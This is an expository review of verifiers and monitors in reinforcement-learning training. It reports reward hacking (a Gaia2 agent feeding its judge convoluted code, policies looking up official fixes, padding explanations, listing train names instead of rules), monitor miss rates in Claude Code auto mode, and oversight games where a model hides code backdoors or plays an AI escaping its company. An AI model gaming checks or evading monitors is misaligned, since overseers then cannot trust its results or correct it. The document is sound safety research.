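*The Verification Horizon* lists three requirements for a verifier. A *scalable* verifier is cheap enough to run throughout training. A *faithful* one gives scores that reflect what the user wants, not a narrow substitute. A *robust* one stays faithful on unusual work and when a policy is being trained to score well.

Most verifiers meet only two of the three demands of scalability, faithfulness and robustness, according to the Qwen Team. Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust but capture only a small part of what users want. Model judges are scalable and capture more, but a stronger policy can learn to exploit them. Human experts are faithful and robust, but nobody could hire enough of them to check every attempt in a training run. Scalability concerns the cost of checking and the other two demands concern its error rates, so keeping the cost flat at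 fixed error rates requires all three.

Users can do some of the checking. The Qwen Team collected conversations between engineers at its company and a coding assistant, and a model labelled each user message as approval, rejection or neither. Excluding the opening requests, 20% of the messages were rejections and 3.5% were approvals. A policy trained with these labels solved 59.8% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for one trained on the conversations without labels. The engineers were already checking the assistant's work, so the labels required little extra effort. However, this kind of feedback arrives only after people have started using a model.

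### A policy that confused its judge

Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta, provides a clear case of a policy exploiting a judge. Its agents use simulated phone apps for tasks such as sending messages and editing calendars. The verifier compares each action that changes something with a reference sequence written by people (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026). Ordinary code checks order, timing and exact details, such as which email the agent answered. A judge model compares free text, such as the body of a message.

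On question-answering tasks, the only action to check is the agent's final message, so the reward depends almost entirely on the judge. During training, the policy learned to fill this message with increasingly complex code that the judge could not evaluate reliably. In one task, the agent had to find the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user. The policy promised an answer but then wrote convoluted nested conditions that named nobody, and the judge accepted the message.

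Froger and colleagues added a check on the message's style that did not depend on the task, and the hacking stopped. The fix took little effort, but they report no hack rates, and a stronger policy might find another way to confuse the judge.

The full verifier was much more accurate than its judge model alone. On 450 attempts that people had labelled, the full verifier had a precision of 99%, meaning that 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct. The same judge model had a precision of only 53% when it assessed each whole attempt by itself. The full verifier also accepted 95% of the correct attempts, compared with 83% for the judge alone.

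Changing the judge model inside the full verifier made less difference. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 all reached 98% or 99% precision, although the researchers adjusted the prompts for Llama. Splitting the work into small questions and using code to answer the exact ones therefore seems to have mattered more than the choice of judge. But this approach requires a reference sequence for every task, so it has the same limitation as tests that rely on a reference solution.

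### Judging the tests

A model can also judge a verifier. The Qwen Team generates coding tasks automatically from changes to public software projects, and some of the tasks are faulty. An instruction may refer to a private discussion that the policy cannot access, or the tests may check something that is not in the instruction.

To find such tasks, an agent explores the project, runs commands and reads the tests. It then decides whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. The final verdict is the majority over several runs. The table compares Qwen-Max's verdicts with human labels. Precision is the share of the judge's positive verdicts that people agreed with, and recall is the share of people's positive labels that the judge agreed with.

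| Version of the judge | Clear instruction: precision / recall | Matching tests: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Three votes | 95.5% / 92.2% | 73.5% / 76.6% |
| Five votes | 97.2% / 89.6% | 72.7% / 85.1% |
| Three votes, with examples | 100% / 85.7% | 78.7% / 78.7% |
| Three votes, with examples and the official fix | 100% / 83.1% | 75.9% / 87.2% |

The judge was good at recognizing clear instructions but less reliable at assessing the tests. About a quarter of the test suites it passed did not match the instruction, even though it had the official fix.

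Each vote in the last row took 27 turns on average, which adds up to about 80 turns per task. This is a lot of work for one verdict, but the judge runs only once per task, so the work counts toward F.

Filtering out faulty tasks improved the trained policy's results on two software benchmarks and made little difference on a third. It also reduced wasted attempts, because faulty tasks were much more common among tasks the policy never solved.

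### Monitoring the policy's actions

Even a good test suite does not show how the policy obtained its answer. The Qwen Team removed later changes from its projects' histories and cut off the internet for tasks that did not need it, but its policy still looked up existing solutions in 4.3% of attempts. These attempts passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts, so training would reinforce looking up solutions.

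The team's *behavior monitor* addresses this in four steps:

1. A program records the policy's commands, network use, opened files and edits.
2. The monitor compares the record with a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening a web page that contains the official fix.
3. If it finds a match, the training program applies a penalty that lowers the attempt's reward.
4. After each stretch of training, an agent reviews a sample of recent attempts, mostly ones that passed or triggered the monitor. Any new trick that keeps appearing goes on the list.

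The team trained one policy with the monitor and one without it, then tested both on three software benchmarks. The table gives the average results, with the total in the last row.

| Share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without triggering the monitor ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed but triggered the monitor ("hacked") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

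The monitored policy passed fewer tests overall, but nearly all of its passes appeared genuine. A developer who compared only pass rates would have chosen the worse policy.

These figures probably overstate the improvement, because the monitor that supplied the penalty also decided what counted as a hack. If the policy learned a trick that was not on the monitor's list, passes that relied on it would count as clean. A hidden check like the one Lu and colleagues used could have caught them. The comparison may also understate what the unmonitored policy can do, since it might have been able to solve some of the hacked tasks without hacking.

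### Does every fixed reward fail?

The Qwen Team concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". Two of its experiments support this. In the run without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high while the share of clean passes fell sharply late in training. In the web page experiment, policies learned to exploit the static judges by writing longer code. The Gaia2 case fits the same pattern.

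In each case, a fixed verifier became less useful as a policy trained against it. But more training against a verifier is not the same as more capability, and neither of the Qwen Team's experiments compared a weak policy with a strong one under the same verifier. The team also did not test whether its monitor needed the updates by comparing it with one whose list of patterns stayed fixed. The interactive web judge was also fixed, but it remained useful for the whole run.

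The rest of the case is argument. The Qwen Team reasons that any verifier only approximates what people want, and that training widens the gap. It also cites Rice's theorem, under which no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given kind of behavior. The theorem applies equally to programs written by weak and strong policies, so it does not show that verification gets worse as policies improve.

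Proof checkers are a counterexample to the conclusion as worded, since a stronger policy still cannot prove a false statement. The reward can stay fixed if someone has written the right specification. There is much better support for the narrower conclusion that judges and test suites need updates while a policy trains against them.

### Cheap checks with escalation

A developer can save money by running a cheap check on every outcome and an expensive one only on doubtful cases. If the cheap check costs a, the expensive check costs b, and a share q of the outcomes goes on to the expensive check, the average cost per outcome is:

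**v = a + qb**

The table applies this to two of the judges that Plesner and colleagues priced, Gemma 4 26B at $0.00045 per answer and Claude Opus 4.6 at $0.1332. The assumed cost of producing an outcome is again $0.50.

| Share escalated (q) | Cost per outcome | Relative to production |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.0071 | 1.4% |
| 10% | $0.0138 | 2.8% |
| 50% | $0.0671 | 13.4% |
| 100% | $0.1337 | 26.7% |

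The cheap judge costs so little that the total cost is almost proportional to q. Making the judge even cheaper would save almost nothing, but making it more decisive could save a lot. If prices do not change, the total cost will stay flat only if q does.

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) works out which outcomes to escalate from a cheap check to an expensive one. Suppose the cheap check gives each outcome a score W between 0 and 1, and the scores are *calibrated*, so that, for example, 80% of the outcomes with a score of 0.8 are correct. Suppose also that a wrong decision costs 10 and an expensive check costs 1. Accepting an outcome then has an expected cost of 10(1 − W), rejecting it 10W, and escalating it 1. Accepting above 0.9, rejecting below 0.1 and escalating everything in between therefore minimises the expected cost.

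Calibration is not enough to keep q low. If half of all outcomes are correct and the cheap check gives every outcome a score of 0.5, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but every outcome still needs the expensive check. The scores also have to be *sharp*, meaning most are close to 0 or 1. A stronger policy could raise q by making its wrong answers look more plausible, which would move more scores toward 0.5.

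Real scores may not be calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues designed an algorithm that adjusts the two thresholds as verdicts from the expensive check come in. It also sends a few confident cases to the expensive check at random, because any bad work it accepted would otherwise go undetected. They prove that its rates of false accepts and false rejects stay close to chosen targets over a long enough run, whatever the policy does. Less informative scores should therefore mainly raise q. However, the guarantee assumes the expensive check is always right, so the system keeps any errors that check makes.

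They tested the algorithm on small Sudoku puzzles, where a policy proposed one digit at a time.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Expensive checks per puzzle | Cheap checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive check every time | 44.2% | 5.32 | none |
| Escalation, 1% error targets | 43.1% | 2.87 | 5.19 |
| Escalation, 10% error targets | 39.0% | 1.24 | 5.18 |
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 | 6.00 |

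With 1% error targets, escalation removed 46% of the expensive checks but still sent more than half of the proposed digits to the expensive check. It reduced the puzzle solve rate by about one percentage point. The method used 5.19 cheap checks to replace 2.45 expensive ones, so it saves money only if a cheap check costs less than about 47% as much as an expensive one.

Escalation helped less on the hardest problems of a mathematics benchmark. Checking every answer gave 63.5% accuracy with 2.8 expensive checks per problem, while escalation gave 60% with 2. The cheap scores were less decisive on these problems, so the number of expensive checks had to rise almost in proportion to accuracy. Kiyani and colleagues varied problem difficulty, not policy strength. But if policies move on to harder tasks as they improve, q will probably rise unless the cheap check improves too.

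### Escalation in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that uses escalation in a commercial coding agent. Claude Code normally asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file, and users approve 93% of these requests. In auto mode, fixed rules allow low-risk actions such as reading files and editing the user's project. The monitor, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, checks all other actions before they happen. In the first stage, it gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the verdict is to block, the monitor moves to a second stage, where it reasons at length before deciding. The two stages use nearly identical prompts, so the second can reuse most of the computation from the first.

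Anthropic tested the monitor on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The first stage flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. Since most actions are harmless, q was probably close to 8.5%.

The lower rate of false rejects came with more false accepts. In a separate set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, the first stage missed 6.6% and the full monitor missed 17%. The second stage receives only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it can add misses but cannot correct the first stage's. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it.

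A monitor with these error rates may still be better than a user who approves nearly everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* suggests auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions than manual approval, based on sessions from May and June 2026. The comparison is rough because a model graded the harm and the sample included only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged.

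### Reading the policy's reasoning

Claude Code's monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because they could persuade it to make a bad decision. Other monitors also read the policy's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. This can reveal an intention to cheat that the actions alone do not show. But *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) points out that this reasoning can also leave out what influenced the answer, or justify the answer afterwards.

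The cost of monitoring depends mostly on how much text the monitor reads. Providers usually charge less for the text a model reads than for the text it writes. Froger and colleagues give prices for Claude 4 Opus of $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written. If the same model reads everything a policy wrote and gives a one-word verdict, reading costs about a fifth as much as writing did. This share would stay the same for stronger models if the two prices kept the same ratio, but it would rise if the monitor reasoned at length or reread the whole record before every action. The share also doesn't measure the monitor's error rates, which depend on whether the policy's reasoning is complete and readable.

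In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used a judge to score five models' reasoning on *legibility*, whether a person can follow it, and *coverage*, whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer. To check the judge, they scrambled some of the reasoning or removed steps from it, and the scores fell as expected. For the models' correct answers to difficult questions, legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% and coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%.

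The results are only weak evidence about scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro had slightly better coverage than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, 99.4% to 97.9%, and using Flash as the judge instead of Pro gave similar scores. So in this one family, the stronger policy was no harder to follow, and a weaker judge could still score it. But Emmons and colleagues did not test whether a monitor could catch misbehavior, and they warn that their method does not replace tests with models that try to evade monitoring. All five models are much weaker than those of late 2026.

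Training a policy to use shorter reasoning can make that reasoning harder to monitor. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reach correct answers with fewer reasoning steps. They rated the reasoning's legibility and coverage with a combined score out of 4. On a set of difficult science questions, the score fell from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 training steps and to 3.48 after 200. It fell less on two other benchmarks.

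They then tried to reverse the damage with a reward for reasoning that makes the answer predictable. The policy writes several chains of thought and answers for each question. For each answer, the training program computes:

**reward = log(p / m) / L**

Here p is the probability of the answer after its own chain of thought, m is its average probability after all the chains of thought in the group, and L is the length of the answer in tokens. If p is 0.8 and m is 0.4, the reward is positive because the chain of thought makes that answer twice as likely as the average one does. If the chain of thought gives no information about the answer, p equals m and the reward is zero. To keep the policy from developing a private code, a separate penalty discourages it from changing which answers follow from a given chain of thought.

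On the science questions, this training recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the savings in reasoning length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% and kept 73% of the savings. The reasoning that the training adds back is a small alignment tax, which raises g, the cost of producing each outcome, rather than the cost of checking. The ratio of checking cost to g can therefore look flat, or even fall, while the total cost rises.

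## When the policy becomes stronger than its verifier

The *capability gap* is how much stronger the policy is than the model that built or runs the verifier. Gemini 2.5 Flash could score the reasoning of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the gap between them was small. A developer who checks new policies with old, cheap models faces a wider one.

### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between a *Guard*, which tries to catch misbehavior, and a *Houdini*, which tries to get away with it. They had language models play both roles against each other and gave each model an Elo score for each role. Elo scores come from chess and predict who will win:

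**chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))**

G is the Guard's score and H is the Houdini's. If the scores are equal, the Guard wins half the time. If the Guard is 400 points behind, the exponent is 1 and the Guard wins 1 game in 11, or about 9%. At 800 points behind, it wins about 1%.

The researchers distinguished skill at one game from general ability, which they measured with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They modelled skill as flat while a model is too weak to play the game at all, then rising in a straight line with general ability, and levelling off once the model plays perfectly, as an adult does at tic-tac-toe. Models' results in a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

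The upper plateau helps with checking where a verifier that uses little compute can reach it. A proof checker already reaches it for any fixed statement.

The main experiments used four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers talk and vote to find one hidden killer, who plays the Houdini.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge, the Guard, picks one.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault in a program. The program must still pass its original tests but fail on an input of the Houdini's choice, and the Guard inspects the code.
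- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a company, the Guard plays the company's monitor, and a third model narrates.

The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the Houdini's general score is 400 points above the Guard's.

| Game | Effect of more general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
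| Mafia | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards improve, Houdinis do not | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is hardly better than the others, because a judge who flips a coin is right half the time.

Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to checking a policy's work. Stronger Houdinis did better at it mainly because more of their altered programs worked as planned, passing the tests and failing on the chosen input. Among the programs that worked, a stronger model's backdoor was no more likely to get past the Guard. In the games the models played, even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half the time against the weakest Guards. The 10% estimate therefore seems to depend on extending the fitted lines well beyond the data.

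### Chains of overseers

The success rates in the table already allow for oversight in several steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next. Engels and colleagues picked the number of steps that gave oversight the best overall chance of success in each game. Adding steps narrows the gap between overseer and overseen at each step, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step.

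Suppose the final model is 400 points stronger than the first overseer, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. The result then depends on how much the game favors a Guard over an equally strong Houdini.

| Guard's advantage at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9.1% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| 400 points | 50.0% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
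| 800 points | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.2% |

In the second row, using two steps reduces the gap at each step from 400 points to 200. The Guard is 200 points ahead at each step and wins each with probability 76%, so it wins both with probability 0.76², or about 58%. In the first row, the Guard is behind at every step, so adding steps only gives it more chances to lose. A chain of overseers therefore helps when the task already favors the overseer, and even then the benefit can be small.

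The games leave out a lot. The researchers told the Houdinis to misbehave but did not train any of them to beat a particular Guard. The backdoors were often obvious to people. The debaters always argued against each other, whereas two advanced models might cooperate to fool the judge. The calculation for chains treats failures at different steps as independent. Each game has a fixed procedure, but a developer can respond to a stronger policy by spending more on each check, as in the attack-and-repair loop.

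### Mistakes that are harder to catch

A stronger policy can be harder to check even if it is not trying to deceive. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models attempt more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model then judged the others' solutions without seeing the correct answers.

The judges accepted most correct solutions, whichever model had written them, but they were much more likely to accept wrong solutions from stronger models. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Part of this drop may be because the judge and solver are both Qwen models, but nearly all the judges showed the same pattern. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other visible errors, while strong models tend to make one early mistake, such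 as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a formula for what such a judge is worth:

**odds after acceptance = odds before × (share of correct work accepted / share of wrong work accepted)**

Suppose half of the attempts are correct and the judge accepts 95% of the correct ones. If it also accepts 32% of the wrong ones, as Qwen2.5-72B did with Llama's, 75% of the accepted attempts are correct. If it accepts 83% of the wrong ones, as Qwen2.5-72B did with Qwen3-32B's, only 53% are.

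A developer could make up for the weaker judge by requiring several judges to accept each attempt. If the judges' errors are independent, their ratios multiply in the formula. The developer would then need 3 such judges for Llama's solutions and 22 for Qwen3-32B's to make 95% of the accepted attempts correct. Running the judges would cost about seven times as much for Qwen3-32B's solutions, and more correct solutions would be rejected, since only 32% would pass all 22 judges. In practice a stronger policy is right more often to begin with, so it would need fewer judges. But models do not make independent errors, so adding judges would help less than the formula predicts.

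Zhou and colleagues took 64 attempts at each problem, kept the ones the judge accepted, and measured how much the share of correct attempts rose. For strong solvers in mathematics, it rose by at most about 10 percentage points. Using the small Qwen2.5-7B as judge instead of GPT-4o made little difference there, because neither helped much. Checking helped weaker solvers more. On one group of fairly easy problems, it narrowed the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

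A more capable judge did not fully solve the problem either. Judges that were better at solving the problems were also better at checking them overall, but on hard mathematics problems their accuracy levelled off at around 65%, where chance is 50%. All these models are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the exact figures are out of date, but newer solvers' mistakes are probably no easier to spot.

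### A different model instead of a stronger one

A verifier does not always have to be stronger than the policy. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had a second model read the first model's answer and measured how much probability it assigned to the words. An answer with low probability is more likely to be wrong. This check takes very little compute, since the second model reads the answer once and generates no text.

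The method's score is how often it ranked a wrong answer as more surprising than a correct one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice knowledge questions, the average was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The difference in accuracy between the two models was almost unrelated to the score. Qwen-7B was better at catching the mistakes of OLMo-7B, a model of the same size from another developer (0.90), than those of the much smaller Qwen-0.5B (0.84). Models from different families seem to make different confident mistakes, which is what this method detects.

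On TriviaQA, where models produce the answer instead of choosing it, a stronger checker did help. Pairs with a large gap in accuracy averaged 0.78, and pairs with a small gap averaged 0.59. A peer from another model family can lack the same piece of knowledge as the model it checks.

Although the two models are the same size, Qwen-7B answered 72% of the MMLU questions correctly and OLMo-7B 56%. In every pair, the checker was at least as accurate as the model it checked. The experiment therefore suggests that a developer can use a peer instead of paying for a stronger model, but not that a weaker model would be enough.

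A developer can partly correct for a weak judge's mistakes by having people label a sample of the policy's answers, measuring how often the judge is wrong, and adjusting its overall score. But Dorner and colleagues proved in 2024 that this saves little once the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. According to Zhang, who cites the theorem, no such correction can then reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. If measuring a policy's accuracy to a given precision takes 1,000 labels without a judge, it takes at least 500 with one. The theorem applies to measuring a policy, not to rewarding individual attempts, but it limits how much a weak judge can reduce the human share of the cost.

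### Average and worst-case false accepts

In the experiments so far, the policy never learned from the verifier's verdicts. Training on those verdicts is a harder test of the verifier because it changes which attempts the verifier must judge.

Suppose a judge accepts every wrong answer that contains a certain phrase and rejects all other wrong answers. If 1% of the policy's wrong answers contain the phrase, the false-accept rate is 1%, but it rises to 100% if the policy learns to use the phrase every time. Testing the judge on a fixed set of answers measures the average rate, but training against the judge pushes the policy toward whichever wrong answers the judge accepts.

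The GRPO update rule can make this search fast on hard tasks. Suppose all eight attempts at a task are wrong, but one contains the phrase and receives a reward of 1. The group's average reward is 0.125, so that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. A correct attempt in a group with one other pass would get only +1.73. A false accept is more likely to be the only pass in its group when correct attempts are rare.

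*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, draws the same distinction between a verifier's agreement with a fixed set of labels and its behavior when something searches for inputs that it scores wrongly.

### Random and systematic errors

Whether the policy can find the worst case depends on what causes the verifier's errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) defines errors as *random* if their probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. This probability stays the same throughout training. *Systematic* errors depend on what the question or answer contains, so their rate changes as the policy learns to trigger or avoid them.

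The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a perfect verifier, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. The researchers then added one kind of error at a time to the verifier. The "python" example at the start comes from this experiment.

| Error built into the verifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Flips some verdicts at random | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
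| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers that are close to the correct one | Accuracy stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls to almost zero |

When the verifier accepted answers that were only close to correct, the false-accept rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every attempt then earned the reward, so the reward gave the policy little to learn from.

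The two trigger words had different effects because each came with a different way of answering. "Certainly" usually introduced ordinary step-by-step reasoning, so the policy kept reasoning when it added the word. "Python" led it to write code and make up the output. In one case, it gave −33.05 for the sum above, when the correct answer is 79.637.

To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues calculated the average score a perfect verifier would give to attempts containing a trigger. When that average is negative, performance tends to collapse if the trigger is common before training. If the trigger is rare, the policy usually drops it before learning to exploit it.

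The verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted how much it would harm the trained policies. In one test, the verifier accepted close answers only if they were on one side of the correct value. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the trained policies did worse, especially OLMo, probably because the reward now consistently pushed their answers in one direction away from the correct value.

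Even very frequent false rejects did less harm. One verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first meant almost every answer, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. This is mildly encouraging for model-written tests, except those that reject every solution to a task.

Using a perfect verifier for one step in ten also helped, mostly fixing the cases where accuracy had stalled. The "python" policy still collapsed on that schedule and needed the perfect verifier every second step.

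### Shortcuts and padding

Egashira and colleagues planted obvious errors, but policies can also exploit gaps in verifiers that look reasonable. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies this with puzzles about trains. The model sees the cars of several trains, is told which trains are eastbound, and has to find a rule such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The verifier checks whether the rule labels each train correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule.

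To detect this, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars and checked the same answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails.

GPT-5-mini produced no such shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all the models tested, there were 40 shortcuts in the ten easiest levels and 458 in the ten hardest. GPT-5 sometimes made its list look like a rule about which individual cars a train had. Models not trained on outcomes, including GPT-4.5, produced no shortcuts.

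These models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained two copies of the same model with different verifiers. With the ordinary verifier, a gap between the ordinary and renamed scores appeared partway through training and kept widening, while with the renaming verifier the gap stayed near zero. Renaming takes almost no computing time, so in this case improving the verifier only required someone to notice what it failed to check, rather than a stronger model.

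Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, studied a more natural mistake in designing a reward. Their policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, explained why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked an AI agent's action. A good explanation cites the features that determined the decision, such as the user's role or the tool involved, and no others. There were only 124,416 possible situations, so a program could determine exactly which features mattered and give every explanation a true score.

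One flawed verifier rewarded explanations that cited enough features to determine the decision and did not penalize extra ones, so the policy learned to pad its explanations. In a typical case late in training, the policy cited eight features when three were enough. On new rules, the flawed verifier gave the trained policy a score of 0.940, while the policy's true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667.

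The table compares several verifiers, using the first run for each. The true score was 0.731 before training.

| Verifier used in training | True score afterwards | Features cited, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 | 5.3 → 3.9 |
| Model judge | 0.865 | 5.3 → 4.2 |
| Exact, with 5% random errors per feature | 0.821 | 4.7 → 3.8 |
| Exact, with 15% random errors per feature | 0.678 | 5.8 → 4.3 |
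| Checks only the decision | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 |
| Rewards citing the right features, ignores extras | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 |
| Rewards citing enough features | 0.667 | 6.0 → 7.5 |

The verifier that checked only the decision failed differently. The policy almost always got the decision right, so nearly every attempt received the full reward and the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

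Before training, the researchers used the true scores to measure how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it scored explanations too high or too low on average. For the same amount of misranking, verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low.

In ten further runs with other software and models, the researchers again compared the exact verifier with the one that rewards citing enough features. The flawed verifier reduced the true score in all ten, but by only 0.017 to 0.096 points, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. The researchers could not explain why the reduction was smaller.

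One of these comparisons bears directly on policy strength. When Phi-3.5-mini started with a true score of 0.672, training with the flawed verifier lowered its score by 0.017, which could have been chance. When the same model was first trained to 0.764, the same verifier lowered its score by 0.087. The more capable version could exploit the flaw. This is only one small model, but most other experiments vary the verifier or the task, not the policy's starting ability.

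### Why some experiments find little harm

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found that policies tolerate many verifier errors. They trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems and swapped passes and failures for every attempt in randomly chosen groups. With 20% of groups swapped, the final score was within 1 percentage point of normal, though the uncertainty range included a loss of up to 2.9 points. The loss was about 2 points at 30%, and performance dropped substantially at 40%. These results fit the earlier formula for random errors, by which a 20% error rate leaves 60% of the learning signal.

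The researchers drew a new set of random errors every time a problem came up, so the policy could never learn to cause them. They state that this does not model a verifier's lasting blind spots. Their results were less reassuring with model judges, whose errors are not random. These judges read the code and predicted which tests it would pass. Training raised the policy's score from 0.487 to a best of 0.900 when the real tests supplied the reward, to 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion parameters, and to only 0.704 with a judge of 4 billion, half the size of the policy. The improvement with the small judge was only slightly more than half of that with the real tests. The researchers ran each judge only once and did not establish which of its errors were responsible.

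Zhang's experiment with leaky test suites is harder to reconcile, because those errors were systematic. Zhang wrote down the main predictions and methods in advance, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks. Some runs used the original tests, about three per task, and others used about 105 automatically generated ones. After 400 steps, the runs with the better tests were only 0.20 percentage points ahead on new problems, and Zhang could rule out an average loss of more than about 0.75 points from using the original tests. The share of false accepts also did not grow, in this model or in two others of similar size.

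Training seems to have rewarded the policies for mistakes they were already making. The untrained models produced the same kinds of wrong output, and Zhang found no sign of deliberate cheating. The largest group of recurring false accepts contained 55 wrong programs, all different.

One likely reason for the small effect is that each leaky suite had a different gap. A policy that finds a wrong program that passes one task's three tests learns little about how to pass the next task's tests. By contrast, the word "python" worked on every sum and padding worked on every explanation, so a policy that learned either trick could use it on every problem of that type. The update also does not favor a false accept over a correct program in the same group.

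*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts, one in which training is robust to false accepts and any hacking comes from the original model, and another in which training amplifies hacking. Both can be right, for different kinds of error. Random errors mostly slow learning, although enough of them can ruin a run, as the 15% row in Arunkumar and colleagues' table shows. Systematic errors are most dangerous when one trick works across many tasks and the policy can find it. Zhang's small models may have been too weak to find such a trick, or 400 steps may have been too few, so the result does not show that leaky tests are safe for a much stronger policy.

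Training against a flawed verifier may do more than lower accuracy. *Wrong the Same Way* cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that a model that learned to hack its rewards in realistic training environments also became misaligned more broadly. Zhang points out that an accidental false accept is different, because a policy that writes an honest program with a bug is not cheating. Exploitable environments may therefore do the most lasting harm when the policy passes by doing something it could recognize as cheating.

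### Rescoring with verifiers the policy never trained on

A developer cannot detect these failures from the training reward, because a successful hack raises the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete record of a training run gives no advantage in detecting wrong answers that the verifier accepted, so the developer needs information from outside the run.

One way to get it is to score some of the same attempts again with a second verifier that never supplies the reward:

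1. Before training, set aside a verifier that checks the work differently, for example with other tests, renamed objects or a more expensive judge.
2. During training, take a random sample of the attempts that passed and run the second verifier on them.
3. Compare the two verifiers' scores over time. If the training score rises while the second score stays flat or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the first verifier.
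4. Inspect the attempts on which the two disagree, to find out what the policy is doing and which verifier is wrong.

Helff and colleagues' renaming test and Arunkumar and colleagues' exact score both work this way. Rescoring can be affordable even if the second verifier is expensive. Suppose an attempt costs $0.50 to produce and $1 to rescore. Rescoring 1% of attempts adds an average of $0.01 per attempt, or 2% of the production cost. If a hack accounts for 1% of passes, a sample of 300 passes has a 95% chance of including at least one example. Rarer hacks need larger samples, and no sample size will reveal a hack that the second verifier also misses.

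Disagreement between the original and extra tests does not prove that the policy is hacking. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed only about 48% as wrong. Many of the others failed because the extra tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the task did not allow, or ran out of time. Counting every disagreement as a false accept would have given roughly twice the true number.

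A single overall score can also hide a hack. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their padding policy on real access rules that it had not seen in training. The policy scored highest overall among the versions they compared, because it cited nearly every feature and so rarely missed a relevant one. The padding was visible only in a separate measure of how many of the cited features were relevant.

The second verifier also stops being independent once it influences training. If the developer uses its scores to choose between versions of the policy, or adds its checks to the reward, the policy is optimized to satisfy that verifier too. Each such use helps fix a flaw in the checking, but the developer then needs another verifier that the policy hasn't been optimized against, and that cost recurs as policies improve.

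## Shared errors and collusion between verifier and policy

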